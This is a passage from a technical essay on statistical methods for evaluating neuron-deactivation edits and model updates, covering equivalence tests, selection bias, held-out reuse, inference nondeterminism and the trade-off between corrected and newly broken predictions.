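Suppose an edit corrects 50 samples and breaks 60, the reverse of edit B. The p-value is again 0.39, so the one-point loss is not significant. But the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +1 points, so the edit could have lowered accuracy by as much as about three points. With a smaller test set, even larger losses could go undetected.

Researchers often treat a test's failure to find a difference as proof of no effect. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested only on a test that had failed to find a difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, notes that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it.

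*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates what happens when a developer accepts every update that shows no significant harm. In its example, an update's true loss is 20 points, the developer tolerates a loss of five, and the standard error is 10 points. The developer accepts the update 56% of the time. Requiring evidence that the loss is within the tolerance lowers the acceptance rate to 0.08%. When only significant harm blocks an update, a smaller and noisier test makes a harmful update easier to approve.

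### Equivalence within a declared tolerance

A finite test can show that any change in accuracy from an edit is too small to matter, though it can't show that the change is exactly zero. The researcher first declares a tolerance m, such as two percentage points. (Many papers call this a margin, but it is unrelated to the margin between class scores.) The usual procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test must reject a loss of m or more, and the other must reject a gain of m or more, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, to lie entirely between −m and +m.

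Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that when this procedure is combined with an ordinary significance test, an effect can be different from zero, equivalent to zero within the tolerance, both, or neither. At a tolerance of two points, edit A's effect is both. Its 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the gain is real but smaller than two points. Edit B's effect is neither, because the test was too small and its interval, from −0.7 to +2.7, includes both zero and two points.

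An equivalence test can also make a non-significant result useful. Vaddi and Vaddi found that switching off neurons linked to false answers raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 points (p = 0.316), which implies a 90% interval from about −0.1 to +0.5 points. They concluded that the neurons have little effect on overall accuracy. The p-value alone doesn't support that view, but the interval would have if they had set a tolerance of one point beforehand.

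Singh calculated how many test questions are needed to show that a compressed language model is equivalent to the original. The formula is:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn/m²

It assumes the true difference is zero, so the variance equals the churn. The table gives the results for a tolerance of two points, using the typical churn in Singh's survey of public comparisons.

| Test | Typical churn | Questions needed, by Singh's formula | Questions needed for 80% power, by Lakens's formula |
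|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All tests together | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

The number of questions needed depends on how many outcomes compression changes (churn), not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU, with a typical accuracy of 37% compared with 49%, but needs only about a third as many questions because compression changes fewer of its outcomes. The tolerance matters even more than churn, since halving it to one point quadruples every number in the table.

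These counts give about 60% power, not the 80% Singh describes. The model has to pass two one-sided tests, each of which fails 20% of the time. The two almost never fail together, so the model passes both only about 60% of the time. The formula in Lakens corrects for this by replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the counts by about 39%.

By this formula, testing an edit with as much churn as edit B would require about 2,400 samples if the edit's true effect on accuracy were zero. If the true gain were one point, the test would require about 6,800 samples, because the gain would be only one point below the upper tolerance.

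Samples with the same prediction before and after the edit cannot affect the difference in accuracy, so researchers don't need to label them. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, labels only samples on which the two versions disagree. In experiments with hundreds of pairs of models, this took a median of 327 labels in cases that needed labelling, compared with 2,906 for labelling samples regardless of disagreement.

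If the versions rarely disagree, we can limit how much accuracy could have changed without using any labels. Suppose edit A changed only 10 of 1,000 predictions. With 95% confidence, the true rate of changed predictions is then below about 1.7%, and accuracy can't have changed by more than that in either direction. But as *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out, a useful update is meant to change decisions, so this shortcut often fails for the edits that do the most good.

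### When only a loss matters

An equivalence test suits an edit that should leave accuracy unchanged. For example, a researcher may want to show that a unit is irrelevant to a task, or may switch off units that respond to gender and hope to preserve the network's other abilities. A substantial rise or fall in accuracy would contradict the claim that the edit leaves it unchanged.

If an edit is meant to correct errors, a large gain is welcome, so a non-inferiority test, which limits only harm, fits better than an equivalence test. The researcher declares the largest acceptable loss and calculates a lower limit for the gain, the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. For edit B this limit is 1.0 − 1.7 = −0.7 points, so it passes if the declared tolerance is a loss of one point, even though it fails the equivalence test at two points and shows no significant gain. Someone with another reason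 to want edit B, such as correcting a dangerous type of error, could reasonably accept it on this basis.

The test also needs fewer samples to show that the loss is within the limit if the edit truly improves accuracy. At 11% churn and a tolerated loss of one percentage point, it needs about 6,800 samples for 80% power if the edit has no effect, and about 1,700 if the edit gains one point.

The same approach can set a limit for each class. Zhang and colleagues show that if an update has to pass in every group of samples, each group can be tested at the full 5% level. The chance of accepting an update that exceeds the tolerance in some group stays below 5%, because the update would have to pass the test in that group. In one simulation with 32 groups of 512 samples, this rule accepted a harmful update in 2.6% of trials. A rule that accepted any update unless the harm was statistically significant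 accepted it in 99.7%. That figure is so high partly because the harm exceeded the two-point tolerance by only 0.2 points.

When Zhang and colleagues tried the stricter rule on real classifiers of handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including some that raised average accuracy, because the groups contained too few samples.

### A limit on the break rate

All the tests so far concern the net change. With enough samples, an edit could pass an equivalence test with a margin of two percentage points while changing the outcome on one sample in nine. Anyone who relies on the network's existing correct answers also needs a limit on the break rate.

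The true break rate may be above zero even if a test finds no breaks. If the true rate is b, the probability of seeing no breaks among n right samples is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for b gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no breaks among 300 right samples, the 95% upper limit on the break rate is therefore about 1%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and also recommends considering how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm.

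Edit A broke none of 800 samples the network had got right, so its true break rate could be as high as 0.37%, well below its break-even limit of 1.25%. Edit B broke 50 of 800, so its true break rate could be almost 8%, slightly above its break-even limit of 7.5%.

A higher break rate can go unnoticed in a small group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If the network classified 50 test samples from a class correctly and the edit breaks none of them, its true break rate on that class could still be 6%. The rule requires held-out samples, which excludes the 200 correctly classified samples in the Arachne experiments because the search had favoured edits that kept them correct.

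The rule also gives the number of samples a cautious test needs. Suppose a network has 95% accuracy and an edit repairs 10% of its errors. The break-even limit is then about 0.53% of the samples the network originally got right. To rule out a higher break rate, the researcher needs at least 570 such samples with no breaks, or about 900 with one break.

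## How choosing units on the same samples inflates the gain

McNemar's test assumes that the researcher chose the edit before seeing its results on the test samples. In practice, people often try many units, keep the one that did best and report its result on the same samples. That result is usually too good because it is partly due to luck. A separate problem arises when people tune an edit only on samples the network got wrong, because the edit cannot create new errors there. Testing on fresh samples fixes the first problem, but it fixes the second only if they include samples the network got right.

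### The best of 512 useless units

Suppose a layer has 512 units, none of which truly affects accuracy. Switching off any one of them changes the outcome on 20 of 1,000 samples, and each change is equally likely to be a correction or a break. On average, switching off a unit corrects 10 samples and breaks 10, but the net gain varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 samples.

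A given unit has only a 0.6% chance of correcting 16 or more of its 20 samples, but there is a 95% chance that at least one of 512 independent units will do so. On average, the best unit corrects about 16.5 samples and breaks about 3.5, a gain of 13 samples, or 1.3 percentage points. (Approximating the coin-toss probabilities with a bell curve gives 1.4 points.) A unit with 17 corrections and 3 breaks has a p-value of 0.003 when tested alone, so the evidence for a useless edit can seem strong.

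On 1,000 fresh samples, switching off the same unit again changes about 20 outcomes. Its gain on the first set was due to chance, so these changes are no more likely to be corrections than new errors, and the expected gain is zero.

Real units differ in their true effects, so part of the selected unit's gain is real. Suppose the true gains follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The chance variation, 0.45 points, is much larger, so on average only about a sixth of an observed gain is real (0.2² / (0.2² + 0.45²)). A gain of 1.3 points would shrink to about 0.2 on new samples. A larger selection set reduces this inflation. With 50,000 samples and the same 2% churn, the best of 512 units with no true gain would appear to gain only about 0.2 points.

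The units in a real layer are not independent. Two edits that change the outcome on the same sample must change it in the same direction, because a wrong sample can only become right and a right one can only become wrong. Units that affect the same borderline samples therefore show similar gains, so testing 512 units amounts to fewer than 512 independent tries. The inflation falls only slowly as the number of independent tries drops. If the 512 units were equivalent to 50 independent ones, the best would still gain about 1.0 point by luck. The overlap also means that if a set happens to contain more borderline errors than borderline right answers, many useless units will look helpful at once.

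Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of overlap among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Taking this similarity into account, about four times as many models could be tested on the same 50,000 images as when it is ignored, with every measured accuracy still within one percentage point of the true value. That is reassuring for comparing whole models, but a one-point margin is too loose for measuring an edit that gains only a fraction of a point.

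### Correcting for the number of tries

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tries. For 512 units, the p-value has to be below 0.05/512, or about 0.0001. The table applies this threshold to a unit that changes 20 outcomes.

| Corrections out of 20 changes | Exact p-value | Useless units expected to do at least this well, out of 512 |
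|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.04 | 10.6 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 17 | 0.003 | 0.7 |
| 18 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 0.00004 | 0.01 |

At least 19 of the 20 changes must be corrections. Without the adjustment, 15 would be enough, and about 11 units whose removal doesn't help would pass as improvements. The adjustment is still valid when units are correlated, but it is then stricter than necessary.

Requiring 19 corrections out of 20 changes also rejects most units that really help. Suppose 80% of a unit's changes are corrections on average, for a true gain of 1.2 points. This unit has only a 7% chance of reaching 19. If the researcher had chosen it on other samples and tested only it, 15 corrections would be enough, and it would pass about 80% of the time. A compromise is to test the ten best units on fresh samples and adjust the threshold for ten tests, which requires 17 corrections out of 20.

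Searches that test many candidates without correcting for the number of tests can find effects where none exist. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another until one seems to be linked to acne. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correction. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake on a language model with random weights, and some of the model's activation patterns still correlate with whether a film review is positive, at p < 0.05.

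The number of tries includes units that the researcher rejected by eye. Suppose someone looks at heatmaps of all 512 units on the test samples, picks one that is bright on the errors and dark elsewhere, and runs the edit only for that unit. That person has still made 512 comparisons. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists decisions by a human analyst among the ways people reuse held-out data. Trying three replacement values for each unit and two scoring rules raises the number of tries to 3,072, and then all 20 changes would have to be corrections.

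Choosing a unit by inspection doesn't bias the test result if the inspection relies on other data. For example, a researcher who switches off a unit because the training images that activate it most strongly all show lettering hasn't used any test results, and can test that edit without correcting for selection.

### Tuning on errors alone

If the network gets every sample in the selection set wrong before the edit, the edit can fix errors in that set but cannot create any. Any change from wrong to right counts as a success, so the search favors edits that disturb the network more.

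If the network starts with 200 errors in 1,000 samples, switching off one of the 512 useless units corrects 10 of those errors on average, or 5%, and switching off the best one corrects about 8%. None of these units improves accuracy. A search scored only on the errors would also rank edit B, which corrected 60 samples and broke 50, above edit A, which corrected 10 and broke none.

Reversing every prediction of a two-class network with 80% accuracy corrects all its errors but lowers its accuracy to 20%. With four classes, replacing each prediction with a random different class corrects a third of the errors and makes every correct prediction wrong. Switching off units is rarely so destructive, but many errors are borderline, and almost any disturbance corrects some of those. Levin and colleagues measured corrections on errors alone, as did Mammadova. In the Levin study, even switching off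 random filters corrected some images.

Testing the edit on a fresh set of errors doesn't remove this bias, because an edit that reverses every prediction would correct all of those errors too.

Results from language models show how one-sided such a sample can be. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of two models the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% with Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1. Among questions that the old version got right no more than twice in ten attempts, 163 improved by more than Cacioli's threshold for noise and none got worse. Someone who checked only those questions would have missed the harm among questions the old version got right at least eight times, where 105 got worse and none improved.

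### Keeping the choice and the test apart

A sound procedure avoids both problems by choosing the edit on one set of samples and testing it on another. Each set includes samples the network got right and samples it got wrong before the edit.

1. Set aside the held-out test set before looking at any unit's results. Keep related samples, such as scans of one patient, in the same set.
2. Build the selection set from samples that the network didn't train on, including those it gets right. If errors are over-represented, score each edit by (1 − p)r − pb, where p is the network's real accuracy, r is the repair rate and b is the break rate. Otherwise the score will give breaks too little weight.
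3. Write down which units and replacement values are candidates, how the search will rank them, and which test and tolerance will decide the result.
4. Search on the selection set as freely as needed, by eye or by program, and keep a record of everything tried.
5. Freeze the edit. This fixes the units, their replacement values, and the program that decides whether an answer is right.
6. Run the original and edited networks once on the held-out set, and report all four counts of the outcome table.

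The final test needs no correction for the 512 candidates, because it evaluates only one edit. At 2% churn, detecting a true gain of one percentage point with 80% power takes about 1,560 held-out samples, and detecting half a point takes about 6,300. If few labelled samples are available, it may be better to search fewer units than to shrink the test set.

If the edit fails on the held-out set, the researcher will be tempted to adjust it and run the test again, but doing so uses the held-out set to choose the edit.

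### Reusing the held-out set

At the usual 5% level, a useless edit has up to a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. After ten independent useless edits, the chance of at least one such gain is up to 22%. The problem can get worse when each result guides the next edit, because the researcher accumulates choices that suit those particular samples. Mania and colleagues compare the theoretical errors in measured accuracy for k models tested on n samples. If the models are fixed in advance, the error is at most of the order of √(log k / n). If the choice of models depends on earlier results, the error can reach the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

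Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 random variables and assigned each sample to one of two classes at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then kept variables that correlated with the class in the same direction in both the training set and the held-out set, each of which had 10,000 samples. A classifier combining 500 of these variables scored over 63% on the held-out set, but only about 50% on fresh data. The held-out score was higher because the classifier added up the variables' tiny accidental correlations with the class.

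Combining units can also inflate the gain. About ten of the 512 useless units would each show a gain of at least one point. If they changed different samples and did not interact, switching them all off would show a gain of about ten points on the samples used to choose them. Overlap would reduce the measured gain, but the true gain would still be zero.

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method lets researchers reuse a held-out set by limiting what they learn from it. A program compares accuracy on the training set with accuracy on the held-out set and reports only the training figure unless the two differ by more than a threshold. If they do, it reports the held-out figure with random noise added, which counts toward a fixed limit on such reports. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false gain. But the threshold was four percentage points, and the reported accuracy could be wrong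 by that much, so the same settings couldn't confirm a one-point repair.

Experiments on ordinary model development have found less overfitting than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred public competitions. Entrants repeatedly checked their progress on one held-out set, and the organisers used another set only once, for the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set.

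The most direct measurement comes from *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). They trained 36,000 models, trying 30 combinations of training settings in each run, and compared choosing the best combination on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy for photos in ten classes by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average, depending on the type of network, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points for a much smaller dataset of sentence pairs. The advantage for photos did not carry over to an independent set of 2,000 images. Rankings of the models barely changed, and Fregonara et al. argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it.

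Their argument applies less well to switching off units. In nearly half of the photo runs, both methods picked the same settings because one combination was clearly better than the rest. Single units usually differ much less in their true effects, so luck probably affects the choice more. The gains are also smaller. An inflation of 0.1 points hardly matters when comparing two kinds of network, but it exceeds the 0.08 points that Arachne gained on test images when it repaired confusions between cats and dogs.

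### Random units and matched units

Even a gain on held-out samples doesn't show that the chosen units caused the errors. One control is to switch off the same number of random units. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, used this control on a language model that invents academic references. For each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors, they searched about 1.77 million neurons for those that predicted errors, and kept between 30 and 224. They then switched off either the chosen neurons or, in five separate trials, random ones. The table shows the share of correct entries.

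| Part of the reference | Unedited | Random neurons off | Chosen neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 59.9% | 82.8% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 15.3% | 23.7% |
| Year | 48.5% | 40.8% | 46.5% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| Identifier (DOI) | 54.6% | 49.1% | 55.2% |

The chosen neurons did better than random ones on four of the five parts. Chen and colleagues report p = 0.062 for this comparison, the lowest value a test on four differences can give, however large they are. Compared with the unedited model, the edit clearly raised accuracy on two parts and lowered it on two others. On the year, the edit beat the random control but still made the model worse.

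The two gains are also uncertain. Each figure comes from about 100 references, and the model writes a new list after every edit, so nobody can compare the same reference before and after. If the references before and after an edit are treated as separate groups, title accuracy differs by 6.5 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Chen and colleagues also tested the edits on topics from the dataset they had used to find the neurons, and did not state that the search had excluded these topics. They checked the selection itself more rigorously by repeating it with shuffled labels, and no neuron passed.

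Five random sets are too few to establish a low p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that with B random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), reached when the chosen set beats all of them. That minimum is about 0.17 with five sets and just below 0.05 with twenty.

A few random sets can also do far more damage than the others and distort the average. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found such a lopsided spread when comparing neurons chosen for particular elements of Python with 200 random sets of the same size. Wilam therefore counted the elements for which switching off the chosen neurons did more damage than the average random set, instead of dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the random sets. In the fully pretrained model, the count was 14 of 16 elements.

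The random control has to run on held-out samples. On the selection set, the best of 512 useless units would beat a random one by about 1.3 points because the researcher picked it for its score on those samples. If only the selection set is available, the researcher can make the control fair by repeating the whole search on shuffled data and comparing the best unit from each search.

Random units can also be too weak a comparison because many of them are barely active. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained on physics problems, compares each chosen feature with the ten others closest to it in average activation and in the size of their output weights, and applies the same edit to all of them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matches five random features to each feature that responds to a single word or word fragment, and measures them at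 the same places in the text. Switching off the chosen features did more damage than switching off the random ones, even among the least active quarter, so activity alone didn't explain the difference.

Both studies use matching to explain an effect on the network's output, but it would work equally well for corrections. If other, equally active units correct as many errors and break as many right answers as the chosen ones, the chosen units are probably just active rather than faulty.

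### Running the unedited model again

Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most probable next piece of text at every step, so that any difference in its answers would come from the edit. But the hardware can also change the answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across 12 hardware and batch settings, with a standard deviation of up to 9% at a common reduced precision. At full precision, the variation almost disappeared.

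Some outcomes change between runs even with identical settings. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports running four models twice on 6,596 versions of arithmetic problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed, about equally in both directions. On 1,000 samples that would be 12 to 23 changes, about as many as each of the 512 useless units made. Rerunning such a model would therefore "correct" around ten errors without any edit. If an edit changes 25 outcomes where a rerun changes 20, most of its apparent corrections and breaks may not be caused by switching off the units.

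When a model chooses its words partly at random, one run per question is even less reliable. Cacioli compared the changes in single greedy runs of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with those across ten random answers per question. A change counted as reliable if the share of right answers moved by more than 1.96 times the estimated noise.

| | Changed in the single runs | Unchanged in the single runs |
|---|---|---|
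| Reliable change over ten answers | 246 | 179 |
| No reliable change | 83 | 1,489 |

The single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, or 42%. Of the 329 changes they showed, 83, or 25%, were not reliable. Those 83 are about 5% of the unchanged questions, not 25% as the abstract says. A missed change is not necessarily a mistake for someone who uses greedy decoding, because a model's most probable answer can stay the same when its chance of answering correctly falls from 90% to 60%.

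Cacioli's standard for a reliable change is also too lenient for borderline questions. It uses one noise estimate for all questions, so a difference of two right answers in ten is always enough. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers from that same unchanged model would differ by at least two about half the time. The total number of reliable changes is also uncertain. The paper gives about 425 in one place, but elsewhere it counts 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations for the same pair of models, which makes 591. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance produced at most 229 apparent improvements in 95% of trials. The 321 observed are more than chance would explain, but many could still be noise.

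Cacioli estimates that three answers per question give reliable scores overall. Three are enough partly because a model is always right or always wrong on many questions, and a few answers show which. A researcher needs many more to tell whether an edit has changed the model's accuracy on a particular borderline question. If the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the researcher needs about 48 answers from each version to distinguish a difference of 20 percentage points from noise.

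## When it matters which samples are right

Edit B corrects 60 samples and breaks 50 others, which raises accuracy by one point. If the samples are photos in people's collections, 60 photos gain the right label and 50 lose it. Someone who cares only about the number of right labels would accept this, but someone who relied on those 50 labels might not. Most research on this question studies models that developers have compressed, retrained or replaced with a newer version, and little of it concerns deactivation.

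### How much can change while accuracy stays level

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues compared language models with compressed copies, most of which stored the same weights in fewer bits (quantization). Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most about two points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. When they removed whole layers from the end of a model, accuracy hardly changed at first, while the share of changed answers grew almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

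Corrections nearly balanced breaks, even though a break can change the answer to any wrong option and a correction has to change it to the right one. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that wrong answers changed more easily because the model's top two options were closer in probability. For Llama-2-70B on the exam questions of MMLU, the gap between those probabilities averaged 0.43 when the model was wrong and 0.76 when it was right. In one 4-bit version, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

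Such exchanges were common in Singh's 2026 survey of 1,707 public comparisons. The median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five. Even among the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, half had a churn of at least 7.2%. Newer compression methods had a median churn of 4.8%, compared with 13.7% for community versions of models from 2023. The change in accuracy was smaller by the same factor, so the ratio was about 5.2 in both groups.

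The ratio depends partly on the size of the tests, many of which were small. Suppose each changed answer is equally likely to be a correction or a break. With 12% churn on 100 questions, accuracy would typically move by about two points by chance alone, a ratio of five or six. On 10,000 questions, it would typically move by about 0.2 points, a ratio of around 50. The survey describes published comparisons, and its ratio is not constant across models or tests.

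Compressing a network by quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, and nobody chooses the changes to correct particular errors. Deactivation makes a large change to a few units that someone has picked for a reason, so the 12% figure can't be used to estimate the churn from switching off a unit. The rule that nearly tied samples change first still applies, as does the accuracy identity, which holds for any two models. Felicio found that nine unrelated ways of disturbing a language model, including layer removal and random noise, changed about the same number of word choices for a given shift in probabilities. Felicio adds that methods which change equally many choices may still differ in how much harm those changes do.

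### Why exchanged errors may be harmless

Developers routinely retrain networks, and retraining alone replaces many old errors with new ones. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If people accept that, they should probably also accept a deactivation with 2% churn.

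Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, examined whether such differences reflect quality by training the same small-photo classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Which images a fully trained network gets wrong is therefore largely a matter of luck, and networks that make different errors are about equally accurate on new images.

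This finding did not hold for networks with little training or for test images that differed in kind from the training images. Deactivation is also less random than a new seed, because switching off a filter that responds to beds will tend to reduce accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels every time.

Many changed samples are also doubtful cases. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared groups of 30 ordinary image classifiers with groups of 30 pruned ones, which had a share of their weights set to zero during training. They collected the images whose most common prediction differed between the groups. Ordinary networks classified 40% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people inspected a sample, they found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others, and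 they found several objects in 59% of the changed images and 40% of the others. If a photo shows a canoe and a paddle and the label is "paddle", a change from "paddle" to "canoe" counts as a break but probably does no harm.

Other broken samples may not have been borderline. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether low confidence in the old version of a language model predicts which of its right answers the new version will get wrong. Across five updates, confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 (where 0.5 means guessing) on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the programming problems of HumanEval. The HumanEval range is imprecise because each update broke at most 17 of those programs. Even so, the result is a reason to check the margins of broken samples before assuming they were borderline.

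### Why a new error can be worse than an old one

People learn where a system fails and stop trusting it there. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with paid workers in a game where an AI helper judged whether objects were defective. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for working out the answer alone. The helper was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern workers could learn, such as failing on all blue squares.

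Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the helper with one that was right 85% of the time. If the new helper made no new errors, workers earned more than with no update. If it failed on objects the old helper had judged correctly, they earned less than with no update, despite its higher accuracy.

The payments explain how this can happen. A worker who knows the original pattern of errors accepts the 80% of judgements that are right and earns 3.2 cents per object on average. In the worst case, the new helper's errors all fall among the objects where this worker has learned to trust the helper. The worker still accepts its judgements there out of habit, but they are now right for 65% of all objects and wrong for 15%, so the worker earns an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. The new helper is right about the other 20% of objects, but the worker still ignores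 its judgements on them.

These workers saw the result after every object, so they could learn the new pattern, but a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a prediction was right. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor who trusts a system's predictions of which elderly patients will return to hospital. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking its predictions for these patients.

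Users may also notice new errors sooner than improvements. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a voice assistant that suddenly misunderstands a familiar request. The user notices this at once but recognises better overall accuracy only over time.

Software can also depend on a network's old errors. Suppose a shop's program sends every photo classified as an iPod to a person to check, because the network used to confuse labelled apples with iPods. Switching off the letters unit corrects the apples, but the network now classifies iPods seen from the back as apples. The program no longer sends these photos to a person, so the new errors enter the catalogue unchecked.

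Some new errors are dangerous in themselves. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, note that an updated malware detector may let through a program that the old version caught. Their experiments used image classifiers and deliberately altered images. Newer networks resisted more of these attacks overall but failed against some that older networks had withstood. Switching off units might create the same weakness if it shrinks the margins of correctly classified samples, even if it causes no new errors on ordinary test samples.

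Low confidence is not a reliable sign of a new error. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested 11 compression methods on three language models. Confidence often remained moderate or high for answers that compression had made wrong. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would miss many of these errors.

### What evidence would decide

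The case for tolerating the broken samples is strong if they had small margins, people find their labels doubtful, and retraining the network would break similar samples about as often. It is also stronger when nobody has experience with the network's earlier answers, for example when it sorts a new archive once, because an old error and a new one of the same kind then do equal harm.

If people already use the network, accuracy alone isn't enough to judge the edit. A trial could give some users the original network and others the edited one, then compare their final decisions immediately and after they have had time to adapt. If other software uses the output, engineers can run the whole system on the same inputs with each network and compare the final results. If the edited network leads to worse decisions or results, the edit is harmful even though accuracy rose.

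### The price of avoiding new errors

Yan and colleagues tried to prevent breaks while training a replacement network. Their method, focal distillation, penalises differences between the new network's scores and the old network's, with six times as much weight on training images that the old network classified correctly. The table shows two updates of a ResNet-18 classifier with an error rate of 30.2%. The corrected shares follow from the accuracy identity.

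| New network | Training | Error rate | Newly broken | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Focal distillation | 26.3% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

In the update to the larger ResNet-50, the method prevented new errors on 2.0% of images but gave up corrections on 2.5%. This is worthwhile only if a new error is at least about 1.24 times as bad as an old one. Yan and colleagues introduced even fewer new errors by averaging the outputs of 16 networks both before and after the update, but each prediction then took 16 times the computation.

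A more recent method protects the margins of right samples. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied networks that learn additional classes. During training, they add a constant to the scores of the new classes, which forces the new network to develop larger margins for the old ones, and they remove the constant when the network is in use. The method also copies right predictions from the old network and from a second network trained in the ordinary way, which requires an extra training run.

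On ImageNet, the old network classified images into 500 classes and the new one into 1,000. The method reduced the share of newly broken images among the old classes from 9.15% to 6.09%, and overall error fell slightly, from 32.88% to 32.76%. A variant reduced that share to 6.02% but raised overall error to 34.12%. On a smaller dataset with 100 classes, the share fell from 14.04% to 9.26%.

In the first ImageNet result, overall error barely changed, while error on the old classes fell from 28.40% to 24.68%. Since the old and new classes have equally many test images, error on the new classes must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%.

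Schumann and colleagues use a simpler method for text classifiers. They train the new network starting from the old one, then mix the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

With a suitable α, this reduced the number of breaks by up to a factor of three while keeping the gain in accuracy. Partial deactivation is a mixture of the same kind, since halving the activation of a unit in the last hidden layer gives the same scores as averaging the weights of the original network with those of a network in which the unit is off. An intermediate value may keep the corrections and avoid the breaks, depending on the margins, so the researcher has to test several values on the selection set.

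Another approach is to limit breaks in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes *ReFrain*, a method that teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer. The method uses held-out images to set a threshold that limits how many originally right answers the model loses. A researcher choosing units to switch off could similarly consider only edits below a chosen break rate and take the one with the most corrections.

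Another option is to keep the old network available for risky inputs. With deactivation, this takes little extra storage because both versions share the same weights, but recognising the risky inputs is difficult. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old language model. Doing this recovers answers that the correction broke, but also loses answers that it fixed. Of three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, which was three more correct answers on 164 programming problems (1.8 percentage points).

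### Weighing new errors against old ones

If a new error costs w times as much as an old one, an edit is worthwhile when:

corrected > w × newly broken

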